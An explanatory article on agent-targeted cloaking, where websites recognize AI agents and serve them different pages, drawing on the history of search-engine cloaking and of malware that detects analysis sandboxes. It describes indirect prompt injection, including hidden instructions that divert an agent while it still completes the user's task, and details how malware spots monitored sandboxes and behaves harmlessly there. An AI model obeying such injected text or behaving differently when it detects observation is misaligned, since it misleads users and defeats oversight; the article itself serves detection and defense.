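# Websites and other environments that recognize AI agents and treat them differently

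## What it means for a website to recognize an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it open web pages or run commands on a person's behalf. People use agents to look up facts, compare prices or book flights. Every page an agent opens comes from a web server, and the operator of that server can often work out that the visitor is an AI agent and not a person. The operator can then refuse the visit, send a different page, or address text to the agent that no person sees. (A model noticing that researchers are testing it is the reverse case, and a different question.)

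Websites distinguished between kinds of visitors long before language models existed. Many send phones a narrower layout, and some have shown search engines one page and people another. The latter practice is called cloaking, which means serving different content at the same address depending on who requests it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) uses the term "agent-targeted cloaking" for serving AI agents different content from people. The paper treats outright refusal separately, because a refused agent receives no content.

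### The path of a single request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a hotel takes dogs. The model requests the hotel's page through its harness, the software that connects it to a browser or other tools. The harness connects to the site from a network address and, while the two machines set up encryption, sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. It then sends the request for the page, which includes short lines called headers. One of these, the User-Agent string, contains the visiting software's self-reported name.

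The server returns a page. If the harness runs a full browser, the page's scripts run and can report on that browser. They can also record any scrolling, typing or clicking by the agent. The harness then passes the page to the model, often in another form. Cloudflare, a company whose network carries and filters traffic for many websites, says that converting a page's code to plain text is now common. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) explains that agents that operate a browser may read the page's underlying structure, annotated screenshots, or both. Finally, the model writes its answer, which tells the user that dogs are welcome for a fee.

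How early a site can treat an agent differently depends on when the evidence arrives. The server receives the address, the encryption settings and the name before it sends any of the page, so its first response can already differ. Evidence from scripts arrives only after a page has loaded, so it can change only what happens next on that page or what the server sends for the next one.

The site's owner may have no part in the decision. Intermediaries such as Cloudflare sit between visitors and the site's server and can block a request before it reaches the server. In May 2026, 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare, according to figures from the survey firm W3Techs cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026).

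### Four classes of signal

Chen and colleagues group the evidence available to a site into four categories: the visitor's declared name, its network address, the traits of its software, and its behavior over time.

**The declared name** is the easiest signal to read. When ChatGPT opens a page to answer a question, its User-Agent string contains "ChatGPT-User" and a link to an explanation. OpenAI publishes the full string so that site owners can look for it. An agent that identifies itself this way is a declared agent. The name is also the easiest signal to fake because any program can send any string, so the name alone doesn't prove who sent the request.

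**The network address** shows roughly where a visitor connects from, such as a home line or a data center. Site operators block addresses with a record of abuse, though Fayolle and colleagues point out that bots change addresses easily. OpenAI and other vendors publish the addresses their agents use, so a site can check whether a visitor using the name ChatGPT-User comes from OpenAI. A verified fetcher is a vendor's agent that a site can confirm as genuine, by its published address or by a cryptographic signature.

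**Software traits** come from the visitor's connection and browser. An encrypted connection opens with an unencrypted message that lists the encryption methods and options the visitor's software supports. The contents and order of the list depend on which program and library produced it. JA4, a widely used tool, condenses the message into a short code that sites can compare across visits. Scripts can also collect traits from the browser, such as its version, the screen size, and the installed fonts and plugins. A site can compare these traits with those of known automation software or check them for contradictions. A set of network, browser or behavioral traits that identifies a kind of visitor without the visitor declaring it is called a fingerprint.

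**Behavior over time** includes typing rhythm, mouse movement, scrolling patterns, and the order and timing of requests. In a controlled test, Wang and colleagues could distinguish seven browsing agents from people and from one another, largely by these patterns. This method requires a visitor to stay and interact, since a program that requests one page and leaves gives the site very little behavior to analyze.

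In August 2025, the software developer Simon Willison told ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser, to visit a test page on his own site. The request he logged shows several of these signals at once (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*). Its User-Agent string was that of an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac, but another header gave the operating system as Linux, the kind of contradiction that fingerprinting is meant to detect. The request also carried a header naming chatgpt.com and a signature that anyone can check against a public key from OpenAI. A site that read only the User-Agent string would have classified the visitor as a person, while a site that checked the signature could have confirmed that it was ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same kind of signature for a newer product.

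Site owners can also misread their logs. About a minute after the agent's visit, a search engine's crawler visited the same test page, and Willison at first blamed ChatGPT for leaking the address. The cause was a Cloudflare setting that he had apparently turned on and forgotten about.

### Crawlers, fetchers and browsing agents

The term "AI bot" covers several kinds of visitor that produce different signals. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, collect pages in bulk to train future models. Search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, gather pages for an index that a chatbot can search. On-demand fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User and Claude-User, open a page when a user asks something. Browsing agents operate a browser, clicking and filling in forms to complete a task.

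Only on-demand fetchers and browsing agents act for a particular person at a particular moment. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* draws a similar line between a bot that works for one company and an agent that works for end users. The difference matters when reading the evidence, because much of the research on "AI bots" concerns training crawlers, which site owners may block for reasons that don't apply to fetchers and browsing agents. For example, a newspaper can object to its archive being used to train a model but welcome a reader's assistant opening an article.

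Vendors also differ in whether their bots follow robots.txt, a purely advisory file in which sites state their wishes toward automated visitors. OpenAI lets site owners use the file to block GPTBot, but warns that it may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user started the visit. Google says that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says that its bots, including Claude-User, honor it. The same rule may therefore stop one company's fetcher but not another's.

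On-demand fetchers are easier to recognize than browsing agents because the large vendors' fetchers usually identify themselves and come from published IP addresses. Many browsing agents run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and send the same User-Agent string as millions of people. Some run on the user's own computer and connect from a home IP address. Wang and colleagues note that these agents look just like their users if a site checks only their name and address. Google's hosted browsing agents are an exception, since they identify themselves as Google-Agent and have their own published addresses.

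### Forms of different treatment

A site that has recognized an agent can treat it differently in several ways. The list below follows the one Chen and colleagues made for their comparison of live websites.

| Form | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No usable page | An error code, a challenge page, or no reply |
| Shortened page | Part of what people get | An article without most of its body |
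| Substituted page | Different content | Other prices, products or language |
| Added text | What people get, plus more | An extra paragraph, visible or hidden |
| Text addressed to the model | Words meant for an AI reader | A request to describe a company in a certain way |

Of these, only refusal is apparent to the agent. In the other cases, the agent has a single copy of the page and nothing to compare it with, so a shortened article looks the same as one that was always short. If the page includes text addressed to an AI, the agent may well recognize the intended reader, but it cannot tell from its own copy whether human visitors received the same text.

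A visible refusal can still harm an agent's later work. Chen and colleagues had several open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) answer questions from block pages, and on most of the pages the answers differed materially from those based on the real page. A frank statement that the page would not open would presumably also count as a material difference, so the result measures lost information and does not show that the models hid the failure. A refusal also leaves it unclear whether the agent's name, address or software caused the error.

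### Harmless adaptation and deception

Some sites treat agents differently to help them. In February 2026 Cloudflare introduced a feature that converts pages to Markdown, a plain-text format with light marks for headings and links, when a visitor's request indicates a preference for it. Models process text in small units called tokens, and page code contains many tokens that carry no meaning for the reader. Cloudflare's announcement came to 16,180 tokens as a web page and 3,150 as Markdown. Some sites also send browsers a nearly empty page that scripts then fill in, but send a finished page to crawlers that don't run scripts, a practice called prerendering. In both cases the agent and the person should end up with the same information.

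Whether an AI agent gets the same content as a human visitor depends on the site. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare's Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* reports a demonstration by the search consultant David McSweeney. Cloudflare passed the request for Markdown on to the site's own server, which was a strong sign that the request came from an AI. The server could then supply different content, which Cloudflare would convert and deliver. In the same article, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft says that site owners often neglect the versions people never look at, and those versions break. A machine-only copy can therefore come to differ from the human one even if nobody intends to deceive.

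Google's spam policies define cloaking as showing users and search engines different content in order to manipulate rankings and mislead users. They exempt paywalls as long as Google's crawler sees what a paying reader would see. This definition depends on intent, which is hard to establish from outside. Chen and colleagues assume no malice and compare the main text of the two copies, so a Markdown version with the same text doesn't count as different. This test is more practical for researchers, but the differences it reveals can have innocent explanations. Calling a difference deceptive requires further evidence about what changed and whom the change serves. For example, omitting a paragraph about cancellation fees may well harm someone even if every remaining sentence is true, whereas omitting a navigation menu harms nobody.

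### The missing witness

People can notice when a site deceives a search engine. In one of Google's examples, a site shows the search engine a page about travel destinations and shows people a page about discount drugs, so anyone who clicks on the travel result can see that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues argue that users can't notice agent-targeted cloaking this way, because the agent reads the page and the user receives only its answer.

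Checking the source may not help much, because the user opens the link in an ordinary browser and the site sends the version for people. The user might notice that this respectable-looking page does not contain what the agent reported, but might just as easily conclude that the model made something up. If the agent carries out tasks, there may not even be a suspicious answer to check. Zychlinski (2025) points out in *A Whole New World* that hidden instructions could tell the agent to finish the original job as well, so that the user sees only a completed task.

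The argument is weaker for a browsing agent that works in a window on the user's own screen, because the user can watch the page the agent is using. But few people delegate a task intending to watch it being done, and even those who watch can't see text that is in the page's code but not displayed.

A paired fetch can help show whether a website treats AI agents differently. Someone requests the same page under two identities at nearly the same time and compares the results. The results may differ for other reasons, since advertisements rotate, timestamps advance, and sites test alternative designs on random visitors. This variation, which also occurs between two fetches by the same kind of visitor, is called page churn, and a comparison has to account for it before attributing a difference to the visitor's identity.

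### Indirect prompt injection

The best-known danger to agents that read the web is indirect prompt injection, in which someone tries to divert an agent from its user's task by placing instructions in content the agent will read. This works because a language model receives its user's request and the text of a web page through the same channel and may act on either. Anthropic calls prompt injection the biggest risk facing AI tools that use a browser.

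Injection and cloaking are often discussed together in agent security, but either can occur without the other. A site that quotes agents a higher price than people is cloaking, even if the page contains no instructions. If a page includes a hidden instruction for AI systems to praise a product, written in white text on a white background, the site is not cloaking as long as every visitor's copy contains it. Google's policies likewise list hidden text and cloaking as separate abuses. The distinction matters in practice, since 76 of the 77 sites on which Chen and colleagues' filter matched wording aimed at AI systems sent the same text to ordinary browsers. Someone who examines only the agent's copy of a page can find such text but cannot tell whether the site is cloaking.

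## Measurements of cloaking against search engines and phishing scanners

Search engines rank pages partly by the words their crawlers find on them. A scammer can therefore attract visitors by sending the crawler a page full of popular search terms and sending something else to people who click on the result. Researchers have measured this practice since at least 2005, mostly by comparing the copy of a page that a crawler receives with the copy that a browser receives.

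Wang, Savage and Voelker (2011), in *Cloak and Dagger*, describe a typical case. On May 3, 2011, they searched Google for the Twitter account of a celebrity, Bethenny Frankel. Google's stored preview of the eighth result showed text and pictures about her. When they clicked on the result from a Windows computer, a chain of redirects led to a fake antivirus scam. When they requested the same address while identifying themselves as Google's crawler, the site sent them to its harmless front page. The site apparently recognized the real crawler by its network address, so using the crawler's name alone did not get them the page prepared for Google.

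Google's definition of cloaking now depends more on intent than it did in 2005. *Cloaking and Redirection* (Wu and Davison, 2005) quotes the definition of that time, which covered any server programmed to send Google different content than it sent regular users, "usually in an attempt to distort search engine rankings." The current policy covers only differences meant to manipulate rankings and mislead users.

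Wu and Davison defined "syntactic cloaking" as any consistent difference between what crawlers and browsers receive, and "semantic cloaking" as the subset meant to manipulate search rankings. Some syntactic cloaking helps search engines, as when a site leaves advertising links out of the crawler's copy.

### Discounting ordinary page change

The first obstacle was that many pages change between visits. An earlier study that Wu and Davison cite found that about 20% of web pages changed on every visit, so flagging every difference would misidentify many sites as cloaking.

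Wu and Davison's first method fetched three copies of each page, two as Google's crawler and one as a browser. They counted the words that differed between the two crawler copies to measure how much the page changed between fetches, and flagged a page only if the browser's copy differed from a crawler's copy by more than that. This rule flagged 23,475 of 250,000 pages, but manual checks of a sample suggested that only about a third of those cloaked. Requiring a difference of more than 40 words raised the share of correct flags to 58%, but the rule then missed a third of the cloaking pages. The crawler copies also came through a commercial internet line and the browser copies through a university's, so the experiment could not distinguish sites that responded to the crawler's name from sites that treated the two networks differently.

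For a second set of 47,170 pages, they made every request from the university and fetched four copies of each page, two as a crawler and two as a browser. They counted only the words that appeared in both copies of one kind and in neither copy of the other. A headline that changes on every visit mostly drops out of this count, because it seldom appears in both copies of a pair. When they flagged pages with more than eight such words, about 90% of the flags were correct and the rule found 88% of the cloaking pages, again judging by manual samples. The rule could still flag a page wrongly by chance. For example, if a site picks one of four pictures at random, both crawler visits may get the same picture while neither browser visit does.

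A correct flag did not show whether the cloaking was harmful. Wu and Davison examined 100 of the pages that the four-copy rule flagged. They judged 33 to be manipulating rankings and 35 to be acceptable, and could not decide about the other 32. One hard case was a site that sent browsers a login page and the crawler the full text.

Wu and Davison's next paper, *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* (2006), automated that judgment. Fetching four copies of every page takes a lot of a search engine's resources, so they first fetched one crawler copy and one browser copy, and kept only the pages where the crawler's copy contained more than a few words missing from the browser's. They fetched a second pair for those pages alone. A classifier, a program trained on hand-labeled examples, then used 162 measurements of each page's text and links to decide whether the page was manipulating rankings.

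The second pair of copies mainly reduced how often the classifier flagged innocent sites. On 400 hand-labeled pages, the classifier found 82.7% of the manipulative pages when it had all four copies, and 91.5% of the pages it flagged were manipulative. With two copies, it found 90% of the manipulative pages, but only 77% of those it flagged were manipulative.

In the same year Chellapilla and Chickering, in *Improving Cloaking Detection Using Search Query Popularity and Monetizability*, turned the comparison into a ratio. Call the two crawler copies C₁ and C₂ and the two browser copies B₁ and B₂, and let D be the difference between any two copies, from 0 for identical wording to 1 for no words in common. The score of a page is then

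S = min[D(C₁,B₁), D(C₂,B₂)] ÷ max[D(C₁,C₂), D(B₁,B₂)]

The score's numerator is the smaller of the two differences between crawler and browser, and its denominator is the larger of the two differences between visits of the same kind. Both choices favor the site, since one odd fetch tends to lower the score. A page that changes a lot between visits needs a larger difference between crawler and browser to reach the same score.

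They applied this method to about 3 million search results for two lists of 5,000 queries, the most popular ones and those that earned the most advertising revenue. Of the pages that the method identified as cloaking, 73.1% were spam among results for the popular queries and 98.5% among results for the lucrative ones. Apparent cloaking was therefore much stronger evidence of spam for lucrative queries, and a detector tested on one group of sites may perform quite differently on another.

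### What commercial cloaking software looked for

All these studies imitated a crawler by changing the User-Agent string. For *Cloak of Visibility* (2016), Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues took apart cloaking software to find out what cloakers checked. The team, most of whom worked at Google, searched underground forums and obtained the ten most popular packages, at prices from $167 to $13,188.

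The six most sophisticated cloaking packages all checked the visitor's network address, its User-Agent string and its referrer, a header that names the page the visitor came from. Four looked up the domain name registered to the address, and four checked the visitor's country. Three tested whether the visitor ran scripts. Two checked whether visitors clicked through the site in a certain order, which a crawler that saves links for later would not do. Researchers had published many subtler ways to fingerprint a browser, but the sellers had little reason to adopt them while the simple checks worked.

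Four of the ten packages came with lists of addresses to cloak against. Three used the same subscription service, which cost $350 a year and updated its list twice a day. That list covered 54,166 addresses, mostly belonging to search engines. Customers' sites could report their visitors to the service, which helped it spot new crawlers. The fourth list was aimed more at investigators and covered more than 51 million addresses belonging to 122 organizations and individuals, including 30 security companies, several cloud providers and universities such as MIT. A researcher on a listed campus network would therefore have received the harmless version of a page whatever name the browser sent. Wu and Davison, who worked from a university address, had warned that their counts would miss this kind of cloaking.

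Invernizzi and colleagues visited each page under eleven profiles. Three imitated Google's crawler and connected from Google's network, by agreement with the company. Six connected from a cloud data center, some as a simple program that doesn't run scripts and others as Chrome on a desktop computer or phone. The other two imitated people, one using desktop Chrome on a home internet connection and the other using mobile Chrome on a phone network. Some profiles arrived through a search page, and those running Chrome clicked on something after the page loaded. Each profile visited every page three times, for a total of 33 visits per page.

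A classifier then compared the copies by their text, structure, images, network requests, topics and screenshots. It also divided the difference between profiles by the difference between repeated visits under one profile, much as Chellapilla and Chickering had done. The team trained the classifier on 75,079 pages from popular websites, which they assumed were legitimate, and 19,867 counterfeit luxury storefronts from an earlier study of sites that fingerprinted Google's crawler.

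On this labeled set, the classifier labeled 95.5% of pages correctly. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of the legitimate pages and missed 18% of the storefronts. Overall accuracy was higher than the detection rate because about four fifths of the pages were legitimate. Some apparent errors were due to wrong labels, because some storefronts did not cloak and a few popular sites carried advertisements that did. Other false positives came from pages that changed between visits, or from Cloudflare's "checking your browser" screen, which the classifier misclassified as cloaking.

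The team then ran the classifier on 135,577 new pages. It flagged 11.7% of the top 100 Google results for luxury brands and 4.9% of Google ads for weight-loss products and mobile apps. If the error rates from the tests also held here, the true figure would be about 13% for the search results and still about 4.9% for the ads.

On these live pages, the most common check was whether the visitor ran scripts. It mattered for 49.6% of the cloaked ads and 22.4% of the cloaked search results. Recognizing Google by name or address mattered for 20.7% of the ads and 14.3% of the search results. About one in seven of the cloaked search results sent the crawler an error code instead of a page. Invernizzi and colleagues counted such errors as cloaking when people got the real page, but Chen and colleagues report refusals separately, so the two studies' rates are not directly comparable.

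### How common cloaking was and how long it lasted

Most of these studies collected data at a single point in time, but Wang, Savage and Voelker built a crawler called Dagger and ran it from March 1 to August 1, 2011. It examined more than 47 million results from Google, Yahoo and Bing. Every four hours it collected the top 100 results for trending searches, and once a day it did the same for 230 searches about prescription drugs.

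To run quickly, Dagger fetched only one pair of copies of each page, without a second pair to measure page churn. It first discarded pages whose crawler and browser copies were nearly identical. It then compared the browser's copy with the snippet, the short extract that a search engine prints under each result. The snippet is useful because it comes from the search engine's real crawler, which outside researchers cannot imitate completely. Finally, Dagger compared the layout code of the two copies, since a blog's text may change daily while its layout stays the same. In a manual check of 317 Google results that Dagger had flagged, 29 were benign, although those sites had also sent crawlers and people different content.

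The rates found in all these studies depended heavily on which pages the researchers chose.

| Study | Pages examined | Share found cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Davison (2005) | 250,000 pages found in or near the results of 412 searches | 3% |
| Wu and Davison (2005) | Top 200 Google results for 257 popular searches | 9% |
| Wu and Davison (2006) | 4.4 million pages listed in a web directory | Just over 1% (semantic cloaking only) |
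| Chellapilla and Chickering (2006) | Top 200 results on three search engines | 6% for popular searches, 10% for lucrative ones (spam only) |
| Wang and colleagues (2011) | Top 100 Google results | 1.1% for trending searches (to early May), 9.4% for drug searches |
| Invernizzi and colleagues (2016) | Google results and ads on high-risk subjects | 11.7% of results, 4.9% of ads |

The rows in this table are not comparable enough to show a trend, because their definitions differ and the highest figures come from searches where people were about to spend money. Even among the drug searches, cloaking pages made up 61% of Google's results for "viagra 50mg canada" but 7% for the median search.

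Rates also varied from day to day. On Google, the rate for trending searches peaked at 2.2% on April 12, about twice the spring average. From April to early May, the average rose slightly on Google, to 1.2%, and fell on Yahoo, to 0.57%. Wang and colleagues suspected that cloakers were concentrating on the larger search engine. Bing had far fewer cloaked results throughout, apparently because cloakers were less interested in it.

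Search engines reacted fairly fast. Nearly 40% of the cloaked results for trending searches fell out of Google's top 100 within a day, compared with 20% of results in general. The researchers could not see why Google moved a page, so some may have dropped for reasons other than cloaking. More than 80% of the pages were still cloaking a week later. Cloaking could evidently be profitable even if a page kept its place in the results for only half a day.

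### Hiding from security scanners and human inspectors

Operators of malicious pages may not care about search rankings, but they cloak so that automated scanners find nothing wrong. Google's Safe Browsing service, for example, scans the web for malware and for phishing pages, which imitate other websites to steal passwords. Several browsers warn their users about the pages it lists. Dark Reading's *Google Report* describes how Google's security team analyzed more than four years of the service's data, covering 160 million web pages. The team saw a growing number of malicious sites that recognized scanners by their network addresses. Google responded by varying how its scanners visited sites, so that the scanners looked more like ordinary users.

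Cloaking works similarly in advertising, where an ad network checks the page behind an advertisement and the advertiser wants the network to see a page that follows the rules. Chen and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that some cloaking code runs in the visitor's browser rather than on the server, so it can examine the visitor after the page has arrived.

By 2006, cloakers were trying to deceive human investigators as well as scanners. *Detecting Stealth Web Pages That Use Click-Through Cloaking* (Wang and Ma, 2006) describes spammers who sent one page to search crawlers, a second to people who clicked on a search result, and a harmless third to anyone who typed in the address directly, as an investigator or scanner might. Other sites showed the scam only on a person's first visit, so someone who came back to report it no longer saw it.

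Owners of hacked websites faced the same difficulty. Cloakers often took over an established site to exploit its good reputation with search engines. The owner kept seeing the normal pages because he or she rarely reached the site through a search result. A human check was therefore reliable only if the person reached the site the way a victim would.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

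Much of this experience applies to AI agents. The commercial cloaking packages relied on the same kinds of evidence that can reveal an agent. Researchers can still use paired fetches to detect different treatment, and can still measure how much a page changes on its own before attributing a difference to cloaking. Chen and colleagues' 2026 comparison is a calibrated version of this method.

Cloaking for malware, phishing and deceptive advertising generally showed machines a clean page and people a harmful one. Agent-targeted cloaking does the reverse, and search cloaking also often doctored the copy sent to the machine. Wu and Davison found pages that sent a long block of repeated phrases about computer games only to the crawler. They also found a video shop that described a film's page to browsers as information about the film and to the crawler as an offer of great prices and fast shipping.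 A person opening either page might have seen nothing objectionable. Keyword stuffing is in this respect the closest ancestor of agent-targeted cloaking, because in both cases the site writes special text to influence what a machine tells people.

Search cloakers made money only when a person opened the page, so any harmful copy eventually had to reach a human reader. An operator who deceives an agent can succeed with only the copy shown to the agent, for instance when the agent recommends a product or completes a purchase. Visiting a page by the victim's route worked for detecting search cloaking, but a user who checks the link does not reproduce the victim's visit, because the victim was the agent.

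The same change weakens a solution that researchers had repeatedly proposed, which is to detect cloaking using the pages that users see. A patent granted in 2005 described a browser toolbar that would send the search engine a summary of each page a user saw, for comparison with the crawler's copy. Invernizzi and colleagues suggested attaching a summary of the crawler's copy to each search link, so that the user's browser could check the page against it. In *Cloaker Catcher*, Duan, Wang and Lee (2017) built a detection system on the user's side, partly because existing methods could not detect cloaking based on network addresses. All of these need a person to open the page, and people who delegate their reading to an agent often don't.

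Imitating the visitor has also become less reliable. Wang and colleagues argued that Dagger could catch sites that recognized Google by its address, even though Dagger connected from elsewhere. If such a site sent the fake crawler the scam, it risked exposing itself to security companies. If it sent the page full of search terms, it gained nothing from detecting the fake. If it sent a harmless page, that page would still differ from the scam that people received. To test the argument, they revisited 20,000 cloaking pages through Google Translate, whose requests come from Google's addresses. More than half of the pages checked the address, and Dagger had detected all of them. However, the sample seems to have consisted of pages that Dagger had already flagged, so the test could not have revealed many misses.

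The first step of this argument fails for agents, because a site that wants to deceive only a vendor's genuine agent can send an imitation the same page that people get. That page is harmless and reveals nothing, so the researcher's two copies match. Comparisons that imitate an agent by using its name can therefore miss the sites that choose their targets most carefully, unless the researchers also have the vendor's own agent fetch the page.

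## Studies of malware that detects analysis sandboxes

Antivirus companies and security researchers receive far more suspect programs than people could examine by hand, so they run the programs automatically in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and behaves harmlessly if it finds any, much as a cloaking website sends a security scanner a harmless page.

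### What a sandbox verdict rests on

Analysts can study a program's code without running it, but malware authors scramble or compress their code to make this hard. *Malware Dynamic Analysis Evasion Techniques* (Afianian, Niksefat and colleagues, 2018) explains that analysts turned to judging a file by what it does when it runs. A sandbox runs the program for a few minutes and records the files it changes and the servers it contacts. Software or a person then decides whether this behavior looks malicious.

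The verdict is based on the assumption that the program would do much the same on a victim's computer. If a malicious program exits early or waits until the recording ends, the record can be accurate yet show nothing malicious. Balzarotti, Cova and colleagues (2010) warn in *Efficient Detection of Split Personalities in Malware* that analysts may then classify the program as benign or underestimate the threat.

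A program can also look harmless in a sandbox without having detected the sandbox. Lindorfer, Kolbitsch and Milani Comparetti (2011), in *Detecting Environment-Sensitive Malware*, found samples that did nothing malicious because the sandbox lacked Java or a file-sharing program they needed. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2023), a conference talk based on data from 5.6 million real computers, described malware that behaves differently on different machines or at different times.

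Attackers have learned to recognize particular sandboxes. In February 2007, Lindorfer's laboratory in Vienna opened a free public sandbox called Anubis, and by September someone had released a tool for disguising malware, advertised as having "anti-Anubis" features. An attacker can learn a sandbox's characteristics by submitting a program built only to collect them. For *SandPrint* (2016), Yokoyama and colleagues submitted such a program to 20 analysis services and received results from 76 distinct sandboxes. Many of these sandboxes presumably got the program through automatic exchanges of samples, so keeping a sandbox private does not necessarily hide it from attackers.

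### What gives a sandbox away

Most sandboxes run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside real ones, because one server can hold many and operators can easily reset them. A virtual machine may differ from a physical computer in the names of its simulated parts, supporting software left by its manufacturer, or small errors in its simulated processor. Simulation and monitoring also slow some operations down, so a program can check whether they take longer than they should.

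Malware can also detect a sandbox from its network connection. A sandbox has to let malware reach the internet, because much of the malware's behavior would not appear otherwise, but it also has to stop the malware from sending spam or attacking other computers. Lindorfer and colleagues point out that malware can detect these restrictions. Malware may also recognize a sandbox by its network address, as cloaking websites recognize search crawlers.

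A third group of cues consists of signs of human use. Someone using a computer moves the mouse, opens documents and gradually fills the disk with files, while an automated sandbox may show none of this. Afianian and colleagues call tests for human activity "reverse Turing tests" because a machine tests whether a person is present.

Sandbox builders first tried to remove the cues. Balzarotti and colleagues review five requirements that the designers of Ether, an earlier system, set for an undetectable sandbox. One is that every operation must take as long as it would on a real computer. A simulated processor cannot meet this requirement because simulation adds work. Ether was much harder to detect than most sandboxes but slow when it recorded a program in detail. A small file-compression job took about 4 seconds in Anubis but 77 seconds in Ether, which was too slow for a service that received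 thousands of samples a day.

### Running one program in several environments

Balzarotti's team looked for programs that behaved differently in a sandbox and on another machine. Their tool compared system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to do things such as open a file or send data. Two runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the sandbox, such as a different reply from a server. To rule these out, the tool recorded the data that a program read on a reference machine, including files, settings, network replies and the time, and supplied the same data when the program ran in the sandbox. A program that checked for files specific to a sandbox would then get the same result as on the reference machine. Any remaining difference in behavior should come from errors in the sandbox's simulated processor or from its speed.

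The team added six known virtual-machine checks, one at a time, to a real malicious program, and the tool detected all six. It also flagged all ten samples that malware authors had wrapped in software known to detect the sandbox's simulated processor or fail on it. The team then ran ten malicious programs without such checks in both environments. Five appeared to behave differently when the team did not replay the recorded data, but all ten matched when it did. The samples are too few to give reliable error rates, but they show that a comparison without replay can produce many false alarms even when both machines have identical copies of Windows.

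Lindorfer and colleagues ran each program three times in each of four sandboxes, which differed in their monitoring method or their Windows installation. They did not control the program's inputs, so they measured how much its behavior varied between runs in the same sandbox and subtracted that from the differences between sandboxes, much as Chellapilla and Chickering divided by page churn. They compared only network activity and lasting changes to the system, and ignored trivial differences such as randomly chosen file names.

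Let D(i,j) be the largest difference between any run in sandbox i and any run in sandbox j, from 0 for identical behavior to 1 for nothing in common. Let V(i) be the largest difference between two runs in the same sandbox i. The evasion score is

E = the maximum, over all pairs of sandboxes i and j, of D(i,j) − max[V(i), V(j)]

A program scores high only if its behavior differs much more between two sandboxes than between repeated runs in either of them.

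The team applied a threshold of 0.4 to 185 samples it had labeled by hand. The threshold caught all 43 that behaved differently and wrongly flagged one other, for an accuracy of 99.5%. The team had chosen the threshold using these same samples, so the figure is probably optimistic. Only 23 of the 43 had evaded a monitoring system. The other 20 needed software that some of the sandboxes lacked, failed on the German version of Windows, or depended on other details of the installation. A difference in behavior was therefore weak evidence of evasion until someone had investigated its cause.

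The team then applied the threshold to 1,686 new samples and flagged 431 of them, or 25.6%. Counting every difference in lasting changes as evasion would have flagged 58.7%, but about a quarter of the samples made different changes even when they ran repeatedly in the same sandbox. The comparison that best isolated evasion, between two sandboxes with the same Windows installation but different monitoring, flagged 15%.

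*BareCloud* (Kirat, Vigna and Kruegel, 2014) compared three sandboxes of different designs with a physical computer, which served as the reference. No monitoring software ran on the physical computer. The team recorded its network traffic from outside and compared its disk before and after each run. This method was harder to detect but less informative, because it missed which processes the program had started and any changes the program had undone before the run ended.

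Kirat and colleagues list four possible reasons a sample behaves differently on different machines: evasion, randomness in the program, differences in the installed software, and changes in the outside world, such as a server that replies to one run but not to the next. They installed the same basic software on all the machines. They also ran each sample on every machine at the same time to limit outside changes between runs, which is also why the two requests in a paired fetch should be nearly simultaneous. To allow for randomness, their comparison counted similar actions as partial matches, such as creating a file under a different name.

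They tested this method on 111 evasive samples and 119 malicious but non-evasive ones. At a strict threshold, every flag was correct, but the method found only 40.2% of the evasive samples. A looser threshold found more than half of them, and over 98% of the flags were correct. The team then used the strict threshold on a larger set of 110,005 samples and flagged 5,835, or about 5%. This is not an estimate of how common evasion was, because the threshold missed many evasive samples and the team had selected programs that were likely to react to their environment.

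### How common evasion is

In 2021, Maffia, Nisi and colleagues published the *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, which examined 183,340 Windows programs, including 20,000 malware samples from each year from 2016 to 2020. They looked for 53 known evasive techniques while each program ran, rather than comparing environments. If a check would have exposed their own system, their tool supplied a false answer so that the program kept running and they could observe any further checks.

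Of the samples that started, 32.0% used at least one technique in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020. Virtual-machine checks became less common. The authors suggest this is because many companies now run their servers in virtual machines, so malware that avoided such machines would miss valuable targets. Checks for debuggers, which analysts use to step through a program, became more common.

Many of these checks also have innocent uses. A program may count a computer's processors to divide work among them, or find the mouse pointer to open a menu beside it. The team excluded the four most common techniques from its counts because in about 92% of tests, the samples behaved the same whether or not the tool countered those techniques. Even so, 8.4% of the benign programs that started counted as evasive. A website may also collect details about a visitor's browser for different reasons, either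 to check for fraud or simply to fit the page to the screen.

Earlier estimates of the prevalence of evasion ranged from 0.03% to 81.4%, partly because definitions differed. The lowest figure counted only checks aimed at Anubis, while the highest covered any technique against virtual machines. Maffia and colleagues cite Lindorfer's 25.6% as the share of samples that tried to evade Anubis, but that figure included programs that merely lacked software they needed. Maffia and colleagues' own figures omit undocumented techniques and include some checks that were not meant for evasion.

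Samples from the same malware family also differed, and only 33 of nearly 700 families used evasive techniques in every sample. Most checks of the surroundings came early in a run, but 11% of samples were still making them in the last tenth of it. An analyst therefore cannot assume that a program has finished checking once it has started to work.

### Computers that nobody seems to have used

A sandbox can hide every sign of monitoring and still look like a computer nobody uses. Operators usually restore it to its original state after testing each program, so that one test cannot affect the next. This also erases the logs, temporary files and browsing history that a real computer accumulates. *Spotless Sandboxes* (Miramirkhani, Appini and colleagues, 2017) calls these traces "wear and tear" and tests whether their absence reveals a sandbox.

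The researchers collected measurements from 270 real users' computers and from sandboxes belonging to 16 vendors. Using half of the sandbox data, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to distinguish the two groups. On the other half, it was right 92.86% of the time. To protect users' privacy, they mostly collected system-wide counts and left out more revealing traces, such as the contents of messages. An attacker willing to read those might do better. A physical computer like BareCloud's can be recognized in the same way if its operator resets it after every run, though Kirat's team had added documents, saved logins and browsing history to its machines to make them look more normal.

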